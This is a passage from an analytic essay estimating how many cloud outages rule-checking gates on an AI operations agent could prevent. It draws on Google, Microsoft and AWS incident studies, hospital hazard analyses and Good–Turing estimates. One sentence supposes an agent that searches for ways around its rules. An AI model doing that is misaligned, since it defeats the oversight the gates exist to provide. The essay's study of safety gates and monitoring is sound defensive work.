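An earlier Google study makes a broader claim with less quantitative support. In *Evolve or Die* (2016), Govindan, Minei and colleagues analyzed all 103 postmortems from two years of failures in Google's cluster networks and its two wide-area networks. They sorted the causes into 19 categories, none of which accounted for more than 13 failures. They write that "most failures are the result of one or more violations of failure assumptions", and argue that engineers could turn these assumptions into invariants and test them continuously.

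One such assumption was that every route to the address of an internal service running in many places should have a length of three, so that no location looked closer than the others. Few people knew this. When one service broke the assumption, all requests to Google's internal name system went to a single cluster, and the system failed. A one-line check would have caught it, so this outage belongs to the unstated but expressible class. Other failures came from traffic with the wrong priority label. Teams had agreed on the labels beforehand, so those failures seem to belong more to the stated but unchecked class.

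In a few cases, automated software shut down every copy of a network's control program. Govindan and colleagues say the software should have refused, because at least one copy must always be running. This is the replica rule again, and a large and experienced company had not enforced it everywhere.

A written rule could also fail because of a bad prediction. Operators used to treat an operation as risky if it would leave less than 50% of capacity. Before a 30-hour job on one cluster's power supply, engineers estimated that the cluster would lose about 30% of its capacity, and went ahead. The cluster actually lost more than 50%, because they had misjudged how the power system and the network fitted together. In the gate formula, the error was in the prediction $f(s,a)$, since the invariant itself was sound.

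Govindan and colleagues do not say how many of the 103 failures they mean by "most", and they judged the failures knowing the cause. They propose monitoring the invariants, which can reveal a lost backup link before the link is needed but doesn't always prevent the loss. They warn that in a large network the alarms can become so frequent that operators stop paying attention. Many of the assumptions were implicit, and Govindan and colleagues call extracting them from code or configurations an open research problem.

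### How many outages begin with a change

A gate can prevent an outage only if some action passes through the gate. In the largest collection, most outages seem to meet this condition. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to its handbook on reliability, covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Google's standard postmortem template has separate fields for the trigger and the root cause. The most common triggers were releases of new program versions (37%) and new configurations (31%), followed by changes in user behavior (9%). Hardware triggered only 2%.

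Software accounts for 41% of the root causes in the same collection, failures of the development process for 20%, and complex system behavior for 17%. A gate would check the trigger, so the 68% for releases is encouraging. But the root cause determines whether a bad release looks different from a good one beforehand, and a software bug often leaves no trace in the configuration.

Other collections give lower or less clear figures:

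- Nearly 70 of the 103 failures that Govindan and colleagues studied happened while a management operation was in progress on the same equipment. They note that the operation was not always the cause.
- Liu, Scott and colleagues attribute at least 58% of cluster-network outages since 2018 to management operations.
- Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. Ten began with a deployment and three with a change to infrastructure. Eleven began when usage exceeded some limit, and six with a failure of underlying software or hardware.
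- *Incidents*, a practitioner's study of several hundred incidents from late 2018, puts changes behind about a third of the impact.

The spread comes partly from differences between companies and partly from definitions. *Incidents* weights outages by impact, while Google counts them. Definitions of human error differ even more. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, cites an estimate that human error causes 85% of data center outages. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, report that human error makes up 4% of the causes of cloud service outages. They applied the label only if a report explicitly blamed a person, so they counted a wrong setting of unknown origin as a configuration problem.

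### What went wrong

Gunawi and colleagues assembled the broadest public collection of outage reports from the early cloud era. For 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, they searched the web for outages in each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news articles and postmortems about 597 outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed the labels for each outage.

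No source gave a cause for 355 of the 597 outages. The other 242 received 340 cause labels, because an outage can have several. Upgrades make up 16% of the labels, network failures 15%, bugs 15%, configuration 10%, traffic load 9%, dependence on another company's or team's service 8%, and power failures 6%. These percentages of labels understate the share of outages each cause affected. For example, upgrades played a part in 54 of the 242 outages, or 22%.

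The researchers were puzzled that so many services failed despite having spare copies of everything. They found that a spare helps only if the system detects the failure and both the switchover code and the spare work, and any of these can fail. Storage servers ran out of memory together because they all had the same bug, and a backup generator failed in the same lightning storm as the main supply. A replica rule counts the copies but does not check whether they will fail together.

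Rules also caused outages. One service added servers and network capacity, but nobody raised the maximum load in a safety mechanism, which was still set for the smaller system.

Microsoft researchers Liu, Lu and colleagues examined 112 serious incidents that software bugs caused in the Azure cloud between March and September 2018 (*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, 2019). Bugs caused about 40% of all serious incidents in that period. Mismatched data formats made up 21% of the bugs. For example, one team changes the layout of a shared database table, but another team's program is still written for the old one. According to Mytton, who quotes the study on his blog, another 13% were timing errors and 7% were constants set to the wrong value.

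Some of these kinds of bug would be easier for a rule to catch than others. A gate could compare a proposed table layout with a list of the layouts that other programs expect, if somebody maintained the list. It could also check that a constant falls within a permitted range. A timing error is harder to catch because it appears only when two operations overlap, and the text of a release contains very little evidence of it.

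The newest study of this kind covers the services that run AI models. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands for general statistics, then selected serious ones with a detailed root cause for closer study. Microsoft does not publish the exact numbers. Two researchers sorted the serious incidents by hand and agreed almost perfectly on the causes:

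| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out graphics processors | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Errors by operators | 12.7% |

In one configuration incident, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed during maintenance, and performance suffered. A minimum like the one for checkout would have prevented this. Most gates would have missed other incidents. In 14.5% of the serious cases, the main symptom was an invalid result, either a poor answer or a malfunctioning content filter. The service returned no error in these cases, so an error-rate threshold would not have detected them.

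Chen and colleagues also found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other Microsoft services. They attribute this partly to monitors adapted from older kinds of service. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra et al., 2023) studied a year of Microsoft incidents to learn why monitors fail to catch problems early. Gaps in monitoring matter for gates because a rule about service health can use only what somebody measures. More sensitive monitors can also raise more false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported for generative AI.

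### Failures that outlast their trigger

In a *metastable failure*, a service stays down after the original problem is gone because its response to the overload sustains it. Suppose checkout can process 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 600. Customers' apps wait one second for an answer and then try again, up to three attempts in all.

1. A disk problem slows checkout to 300 requests per second for a minute. Requests arrive faster than checkout can process them, and a queue builds up to its limit of 5,000.
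2. Requests now wait longer than a second, so the apps give up and send them again. With three attempts for each purchase, 1,800 requests arrive per second.
3. The disk recovers, and checkout can process 1,000 per second again. But it works through the queue in order, and a full queue takes five seconds to clear. By the time checkout reaches a request, the app has stopped waiting.
4. Every attempt still fails, so the apps keep sending 1,800 requests per second. The queue stays full. Checkout is working at full speed and completing almost no purchases that anyone is still waiting for.

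Let $u$ be the number of new requests per second, $c$ the capacity and $r$ the number of attempts. The service works normally if $u < c$. Once every attempt is failing, the load rises to $ru$, and the service cannot recover by itself if $ru > c$. It is therefore vulnerable whenever

$$\frac{c}{r} < u < c$$

which here means anywhere between 333 and 1,000 requests per second. At 600, the service has two possible conditions that can each last indefinitely, one healthy and one not.

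Gunawi and colleagues describe several real "recovery storms". In one, client programs responded to a configuration error by sending so many queries that they overwhelmed a database cluster, and they then kept retrying. In another, so many virtual machines rebooted at once that the storage system holding their images could not keep up. In an Amazon outage, storage servers that had lost some of their copies of customers' data searched for space to make new ones. There was not enough, so they kept sending requests, which added to the load. A rule requiring a certain number of copies was therefore part of what kept the storm going.

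Such failures are hard to prevent with rules about the current state. Before the disk problem, checkout has all its copies, its load is well below capacity, and every invariant on an ordinary list holds. Afterwards, all the machines are healthy again and the rule "load must stay below capacity" is violated, but the gate has no proposed action to reject. An agent that restarts checkout may make things worse, because a restarted service often begins with an empty cache and has to fetch everything from the database. Gunawi and colleagues report a case in which switching to another data center overloaded a database for this reason.

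A rule can still prevent the loop if somebody has anticipated the loop. The rule could require $c > ru$ at all times, but checkout would then need capacity for more than 1,800 requests per second to serve 600. Limiting retries to 10% of new requests takes far less capacity. The load then never exceeds 660 requests per second, and the queue empties in about 15 seconds once the disk recovers. Because this rule can be written, the outage counts as unstated but expressible. But the rule covers only this loop. The storage servers and the rebooting virtual machines would each have needed a different one, and nobody will have written a rule for a loop that hasn't been recognized.

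Without such a rule, the usual fix is to reject customers' requests until the queue clears. A gate that forbids rejecting requests would block that fix.

Gunawi and colleagues discuss recovery storms as one cause of load problems, alongside surges of users, faulty upgrades and misconfiguration. They don't count recovery storms separately, so we can't tell from their collection how common metastable failures are.

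### Sorting the causes into the four classes

Sorting the published categories into the four classes of outage requires inference, because none of these studies recorded whether an outage had violated a rule or whether anyone had written one. In the estimates below, a category counts toward the low figure if its description names something a program could plausibly check before a change, such as a number of copies or an expiry date. It counts only toward the high figure if its description omits the details needed to decide.

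For the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the low figure of 26% combines misconfiguration (13.1%) and operator errors (12.7%), which include expired credentials and outdated components. The high figure of 44% adds updates that leave two components with incompatible settings (6.4%), missing settings or limits that are too rigid for a surge in traffic (5.0%), and missing checks on data (6.7%). The remaining incidents involved worn-out hardware, other bugs and misuse by customers.

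Gunawi and colleagues' collection lists some outages under more than one cause, so adding the categories together would count those outages twice. Configuration appears in 34 outages and human error in 14, with 9 in both. Together they account for 39 different outages, or 16% of the 242 with a known cause. Including upgrades raises the total to between 82 and 86 outages, or about 35%. These totals exclude load because it comes mainly from surges of users or from causes that mostly appear under another label.

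Google's list of triggers gives the widest range. Only capacity management (5%) clearly belongs in the low figure. A rule might or might not have stopped the outages triggered by configuration releases and new program versions, so including both brings the high figure to 73%. That assumes the gate also receives error rates from a trial on a few users. If the gate reads only configuration, the high figure falls to 36%.

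For Google's cluster networks, the low estimate counts the outages that the capacity invariant alone could have stopped, and the high estimate counts those that the whole gate could have stopped. These are 47% and 84% of the outages triggered by operations, which make up at least 58% of all outages. Multiplying by that minimum gives $0.47 \times 0.58 = 27\%$ and $0.84 \times 0.58 = 49\%$ of all outages.

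| Collection | A rule could have stopped it | Not expressible |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: serious generative AI incidents | 26–44% | 56–74% |
| Gunawi and colleagues: outages with a known cause | 16–35% | 65–84% |
| Google: outages by trigger, 2010–2017 | 5–73% | 27–95% |
| Liu, Scott and colleagues: cluster-network outages | 27–49% | 51–73% |

A quarter to a half seems a reasonable guess for the share of all outages that a rule could have stopped, though the categories are too coarse to exclude a figure somewhat outside that range. Govindan and colleagues' "most" is higher, perhaps because it includes assumptions that hardware failures can break without anyone proposing an action. For an operations agent, outages triggered by an operation may be the better comparison, since those are the ones it could cause. In the cluster networks, the range for that group is 47–84%. But agents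 may not make the same kinds of mistakes as Google's engineers and programs.

The split among the three classes of outages that rules could have stopped is much less certain. In the collections of Chen, Gunawi and Google's handbook, any one class could make up anywhere from none to nearly all of these outages, because the categories don't show whether a rule existed.

The estimate for cluster networks is rougher because it depends on what counts as a written guarantee. Published advice recommended gradual rollout with close monitoring long before Google built its gate, and those mechanisms apply to 74% of the outages that operations triggered. If published advice counts, up to 43% of all cluster-network outages were stated but unchecked, and as few as 6% were unstated but expressible. If only a company's own specific promises count, the stated but unchecked share could be zero and the unstated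 but expressible share as high as 49%. A few cases, such as the capacity formula that ignored slow links, were stated and checked, but nobody has counted them.

Whether a rule could have limited an outage can depend on what the rule checks. On 27 April 2022, a configuration change intended to improve Gmail's performance delayed email around the world for about an hour. In its postmortem, Google said it planned to make future changes in stages instead of everywhere at once. A rule requiring stages would have contained the outage, and a program can check it easily. But the change might have passed a rule that covered only its content.

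### What the reports leave out

All of these estimates depend on which incidents people wrote up, and how. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the largest ready-made set of public reports, with 950 from five sources. It was built to test whether AI models can identify the causes of incidents. It would also suit a study of which outages broke a rule, since 911 of the reports include a root cause. It mentions categories such as configuration errors and cascading failures, but gives no count for each.

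The mix of companies would distort any such count. Atlassian, which makes software for office and development teams, contributed 429 of the 950 reports, or 45%. Google Cloud contributed 176, GitHub 144, Azure 120 and Google Workspace 81. Tran, Ha and colleagues left out AWS, whose reports they praise, because it had published only 17. They also dropped three companies whose reports mostly lacked enough detail on causes and repairs.

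The reports also differ in clarity. Two researchers independently marked the passages that described each cause, and Tran, Ha and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was about 0.9 for Google and Azure, but about 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supplied 60% of the reports. If careful readers disagree about which passages describe the cause, they will probably disagree more about whether a rule could have prevented the outage.

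Public reports include especially little detail about how an outage was detected. Sillito and Kutomi reviewed 584 reports and found 15 that met their criteria, which included describing the cause, detection, investigation and repair. They also required reports to be in English and about incidents since 2015, so missing detail doesn't explain every rejection. But they found that most reports covered the cause and repair, often to reassure customers, and left out the detection and investigation. Without knowing how an outage was detected, it is hard to know what data would have been available to a gate at the time.

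Internal collections have more detail but are selective in other ways. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied serious incidents in a Microsoft service with hundreds of millions of users. According to slides by Satarin (2023), the service was Microsoft Teams and the study covered 152 incidents, all with complete postmortems. One incident was at the highest severity level, about 30% were at the second and about 70% were at the third. A set like this leaves out small failures, which a simple rule might often stop.

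Google's postmortems have a different gap, because they leave out repeat failures. Govindan and colleagues explain that nobody writes a new postmortem when a failure repeats an earlier one, because there is nothing new to learn. But the repairs listed in the first postmortem may already include a rule against the repeat. Omitting repeats therefore makes the class of outages with a stated but unchecked rule look smaller than it is.

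Outages that rules prevent rarely appear in incident reports, so the reports understate how many outages rules can stop. Suppose a company would have 100 outages a year without a gate, and rules could stop 60 of them. If its rules stop 50, the other 50 produce postmortems, and only 10 of those describe something a rule could have stopped. A researcher who reads them will conclude that rules can stop 20% of outages, when the true figure is 60%. Liu, Scott and colleagues tried to avoid this error by also describing cases in which the gate had worked, but they could not compile a full list because nobody can define precisely what counts as an outage that almost happened.

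Now that the gate has cut the time lost to outages by 82%, they report that their new outages are nearly always unique and hard to prevent with simple principles, even in hindsight.

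## Estimating how many hazards a list leaves out

If nearly every new outage is unique, past outages are a poor guide to which rules are missing, but they can still help estimate roughly how many are. Ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of its animals, and their methods also work for incidents. More direct evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared experts' lists of hazards with the incidents staff reported.

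### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a team has sorted $n$ incidents into types, and $N_1$ of those types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, take one incident out of the collection and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. Its type is new to the other $n-1$ incidents only if it occurred once. Repeating this for every incident gives $N_1$ surprises in $n$ tries. In symbols, if an incident is of type $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

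$$E\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the chance that an incident is of a type absent from the $n-1$ before it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 real incidents from about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs on language models. In each incident, something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped notice, with 1, 4, 5, 4 and 8 incidents. Only one class has a single incident, so the estimate is $1/22$, or about 5%.

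An estimate from 22 incidents is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 22 incidents and 95% confidence this comes to 1.13, which is uninformative because a probability can only be between 0 and 1. For the 242 outages with a known cause that Gunawi and colleagues collected, it would be 33 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 2,600 incidents, far more than most companies have. The bound has to hold for every possible mix of types, so the actual error is usually smaller.

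### How finely to sort

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Wu found at least 28 separate silent failures within the 22 incidents and writes that no two took the same form. If each form is a type, every type has occurred once and the estimate rises from 5% to 100%. (The true figure is probably a little lower, since Wu also describes a bug that came back two days after its repair.)

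Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gives 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. Each step increased the share of the same recordings that fell into types with few examples. A much finer sorting of sensor data put about 95% of it in types with fewer than five examples.

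For a safety specification, it is sensible to count two outages as the same type if the same rule would have stopped both. $N_1/n$ then estimates the chance that the next outage will need a rule that no earlier outage needed. Sorting outages this way still takes judgment. Google's faulty order to remove rack switches is a one-off if the type is "bug in the removal program", but one of many if the type is "removing equipment that still carries traffic".

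### When the source of incidents changes

Good–Turing assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Software testing comes close to meeting this assumption. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its path through the tested program corresponds to a species. If 20 paths have occurred only once in a million inputs, the next input has about a 0.002% chance of taking a new path.

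*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an input that exposed an error would be a new species. Böhme tested the estimate on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimate performed well even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to earlier results.

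However, the bound applies only to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate, and a fuzzer can run millions of tests on a program that stays the same. A running service changes every week, so an estimate based on last year's incidents can't account for the hazards that new releases bring. It also can't account for changes in the mistakes the operations agent is likely to make. Those change when the company gives the agent a new model and, if the agent searches for ways around its rules, each time a rule is added.

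Repairs also change the source, but their effect is easier to predict. Suppose a service has 20 outages a year, and an estimated 25% of them will be of types the team hasn't seen. If the team writes a working rule for every type it has seen, the service will then have only about five outages a year, all of new types.

### Many rare hazards

How quickly the rate falls as the team adds rules depends on how the remaining risk is spread. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks it may hardly fall. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make such cars acceptably safe if the world holds a heavy tail of surprises, meaning a huge number of events that are each very unlikely but together make up a large share of the risk.

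An invented example shows the arithmetic. A service has ten common hazards, each of which causes an outage once a year on average, and 10,000 rare ones, each of which does so once in a thousand years. Each group causes ten outages a year. Whenever a hazard causes an outage, the team writes a rule that stops it from ever doing so again. If hazard $i$ strikes at rate $\lambda_i$, the expected outage rate after $t$ years is

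$$R(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

| Years of adding rules | Outages per year from common hazards | From rare hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

After 20 years, the team has ten rules for common hazards and about 200 for rare ones. The rules for common hazards halved the outage rate, while those for rare hazards together prevent one outage every five years.

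Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a rare case may consist entirely of familiar things. A car may recognize pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it has to act differently when a construction worker is holding the pole. Putting more cars on the road also increases the number of rare cases they encounter. The industry has responded by having the car call a remote human when it is uncertain, which works only if the car detects that it needs help. A gate that escalates hard cases to a person has the same weakness, because someone has to write the condition that triggers escalation.

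Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is for cloud outages. Liu and colleagues remark that Google's new cluster outages are nearly always unique, which fits the later rows of the table. But the example assumes that each rule stops one hazard, and a good rule can stop many. If one rule stopped 1,000 of the rare hazards in the example, it would prevent one outage a year. Google's capacity rule blocked a bug that nobody had foreseen. Wu similarly distinguishes between the trigger of an incident, the flaw that spreads it and the gap that hides it. A system has a limited number of flaws that spread errors, even though the possible triggers, such as malformed characters in a web page, are endless. The heavy-tail argument is therefore much stronger against rules that each describe a past accident than against rules that describe a safe state.

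### Two teams and one process

It is also possible to estimate what a list leaves out before anything has gone wrong. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. With hazards, two reviewers work separately. If one lists $a$ hazards, the other lists $b$, and $m$ are on both lists, then $m/b$ estimates the share of all hazards that the first reviewer found. The estimated total is

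$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{m}$$

For example, two teams at English hospitals in the same trust each carried out a *failure mode and effects analysis* of how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In this kind of analysis, a team maps the steps of a process, lists what could go wrong at each and scores the risks. According to *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), each team listed about 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. That gives an estimated total of $50 \times 50 / 17 \approx 147$. The two lists together contain 83, so about 64 failures, or 44% of the total, are on neither.

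The teams also recommended safeguards, which are closer to rules. One made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with nine in common. The same formula gives about 113 possible recommendations, half of which neither team made.

These totals are probably too low. The formula assumes that the two reviewers find hazards independently. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everybody, and people with similar training overlook the same things. Both raise the overlap, which lowers the estimate. Two AI models trained on much the same text would have this problem too.

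### Experts' lists compared with real incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the two teams' lists against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the database, so the teams' omissions were not limited to rare failures.

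Studies of radiotherapy found similar gaps. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) gave hospital staff a list of 23 failures that experts had identified and asked them to report incidents for 15 months (*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*). Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) compared 36 predicted failures in lung treatment with two years of incidents (*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*). They also cite a study by Yang's group of another treatment.

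| Study | Incidents | Not on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 42 (32%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Yang's group | 33 | 13 (39%) |

The four results are surprisingly close, given how much such lists vary in length and detail. Rules based on one of these lists would probably cover fewer incidents than the list itself, because somebody still has to turn each hazard into a check.

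The studies disagree on how much the gaps matter. Gilmore and Rowbottom and Yang's group both found that the incidents missing from their lists were minor on average. Kornek and colleagues added 16 failures to their list after the reports came in, and the new ones scored as high for risk as the original 23. In the highest-scoring new failure, a clerk mistypes a returning patient's date of birth, the computer doesn't find the old record, and the clerk creates a second one that lacks the earlier radiation dose.

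Gilmore and Rowbottom report enough detail for a rough Good–Turing estimate. Their 13 unpredicted incidents comprised six delays, three scheduling problems, two missed scans, one communication error and one software fault. Only the last two types occurred once. The estimated chance that the next incident is missing from a list combining the experts' predictions with everything in the incident log is therefore $2/38$, or 5%, compared with 34% for the experts' list alone. The sample is small, and "delay" is a broad type. If each of the 13 incidents counted as its own type, the estimate would again be 34%. Still, the comparison suggests that experts' predictions and incident logs leave out different hazards, and that using both is worthwhile.

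### Omissions and unusual conditions

Gilmore and Rowbottom say their list has gaps because the team had mostly discussed wrong actions, and much less often late or missing ones. The omitted doses in the antibiotics study fit the same pattern. Rules for operations agents have the same gap. If an agent fails to add needed capacity before a sale, the gate has no action to reject.

Chemical companies have listed hazards for decades using *process hazard analysis*, a structured review of what could go wrong in a plant. US regulations have required it for certain highly hazardous processes since the early 1990s. Kaszniak's *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and concludes that companies keep misapplying the analysis methods, which leaves hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". An unappreciated hazard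 may already be on the list, and then a longer list wouldn't help.

Accident investigations can show that an analysis missed something, but not how often analyses do. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) says that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of startup, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. Tew and Bridges both work for a consultancy in this field, so the figure may overstate the gap, but the direction is plausible because people tend to picture a plant in normal operation when they imagine what could go wrong. This matters for an operations agent because it does much of its work when a service is not in normal operation.

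A July 2025 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists ten common failings of these analyses. One is poor identification of hazards, but others include insufficient documentation of previous incidents and failure to follow up on recommendations. If a cloud company's review recommended a safeguard that nobody built, an outage it would have prevented would belong to the stated but unchecked class.

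### Google's use of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that prompts its users to consider omissions. It belongs to a framework by Nancy Leveson of MIT that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability engineers describe how they adopted STPA.

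The engineers first draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. For every command, they then look for four kinds of unsafe behavior. For an agent that can restart the checkout service, invented examples might be:

- The controller doesn't give a command that the system needs. Checkout hangs, and the agent doesn't restart it.
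- It gives a wrong or inadequate command. The agent restarts the database instead.
- It gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The agent restarts every copy at once instead of one after another.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. The agent restarts two copies out of five and leaves the others on the old version.

Engineers turn each unsafe behavior into a safety requirement by reversing it. They then look for what could cause the system to break that requirement, including wrong feedback and commands that never arrive.

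Google's example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than it has. The program must never cut a quota below what the service needs. In 2021 it received a usage figure far below a critical service's actual usage, and it calculated a new quota to match. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

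The obvious rule would not have helped:

```
new_quota >= measured_usage
```

The new quota satisfied it because the measurement was wrong. A rule requiring the service's owner to confirm any large cut before it takes effect would have prevented the outage, and a gate could easily check that rule. The hazard therefore seems to be unstated but expressible. Before using STPA, Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated quotas than to the feedback it relied on.

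The article reports that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems before they led to outages. This is good evidence that the existing lists were far from complete, but much weaker evidence that the new ones are complete, since the article gives no count of outages that an analysis failed to predict. The quota example also benefits from hindsight. The four questions cover every command in the diagram, but they don't cover a loop that nobody has drawn. Google also says that engineers need a lot of study and a mentor before they can apply the method well, so results may vary between teams, as they did in the hospitals. Comparing the lists of two independent teams would be an easy test.

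### Twenty-two silent failures in one AI system

The system in Wu's study had 90 invariants with 827 automated checks, as well as 4,286 software tests. Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught each one. They could not have fully prevented any of the incidents and would have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 involved something that no invariant had addressed.

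One incident began when the assistant finished a task and saved a note about it in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file reserved by the software that runs the assistant. If that file contains any text, the model receives an instruction to reply with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention, and the messaging layer deletes the code word before sending the reply. For 13 hours, the user received no answer to any message, although every component worked as designed. A short rule now prevents this by barring the model's file tools from writing to reserved files.

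Wu added guards after each incident and judged that they would at least half block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87%). Most of these incidents were therefore probably unstated but expressible, at least in hindsight. This share is far larger than the collections of incident reports suggest for outages in general, but there are several reasons not to generalize from it. The study included only incidents in which all automated indicators had stayed green, which almost guarantees the 0% for prevention. The guards include code scans and daily audits as well as checks that a gate could run. Wu and an AI model, Claude, built the system, wrote the postmortems and classified the incidents, with no independent reviewer.

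New silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defenses accumulated. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but so would a quickly changing system or a team that gets better at noticing failures. The five broad classes, however, needed no changes for the last nine incidents.

The defenses caused some of the new failures. A helper program for retrying failed steps silently stopped 20 scripts partway through. A tool that kept the actual job schedule in line with the declared one led to three incidents. For months, 67 of the checks ran empty code and passed every time. Wu discovered this only when a deliberate violation failed to set off a new check. Wu's team now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding another. Incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks while development continued at the same pace, though Wu cautions that other changes may explain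 the drop.

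## Single outages read against the rules that existed

Interacting safeguards also contributed to one of the largest cloud outages of 2025, at AWS. The public record of that outage is detailed enough to compare each step with the rules that existed at the time. Comparisons like this can show what a rule would have had to check, and when. A few outages are too small a sample to estimate what share of all outages rules could stop, especially since AWS publishes full accounts only of events with broad and significant impact, and lists 18 since April 2011.

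### An empty address record at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. Late on 19 October 2025, DNS stopped returning any addresses for DynamoDB's main name in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the cause and the 14 and a half hours of disruption that followed.

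That name points to hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. AWS constantly adjusts the list using two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and writes a *plan*, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should get. A DNS Enactor then applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate zones, so that updates continue if one fails.

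Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints. At each endpoint it needs a lock, which lets only one Enactor write at a time, and if another Enactor holds the lock, it waits and tries again. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk what went wrong, and Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a transcript. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

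1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts work. It fails to get a lock several times in a row and falls far behind.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
3. Enactor A finally gets the lock for the main endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check is now many plans out of date.
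4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main endpoint now points to nothing.

Anyone who asked for DynamoDB's address received a valid reply with no addresses in it. The next plan should have corrected this quickly, but another safeguard required every update to save a pointer to the previously active plan, so that an operator could return to it. That plan no longer existed and the code could not handle its absence, so every later update failed. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and many of their tools relied on the Enactors. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

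The fresh-check assumption from the proof about gates failed here. The lock stopped two Enactors from writing at once, but it didn't make an Enactor repeat its check after a long wait. A safer design would test the plan's age in the same transaction that applies the plan. Route 53 probably allows this, because the Enactors already use a similar method for the lock. Each update begins by deleting the lock record in its expected form and recreating it, and the whole update fails if the record has changed.

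This phase fits best in the stated but unchecked class. The code required a plan to be newer than the one it replaces, but nothing tested this when Enactor A wrote the old plan. Repeating the existing check at that point would have prevented the outage without a new rule. The phase could also be classed as unstated but expressible. According to Howard, the team had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, and thought this harmless because another plan would soon follow. On that view, the guarantee that mattered was "never delete the plan in use", and neither AWS nor Howard mentions anyone having written it down.

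### What "never zero addresses" would have stopped

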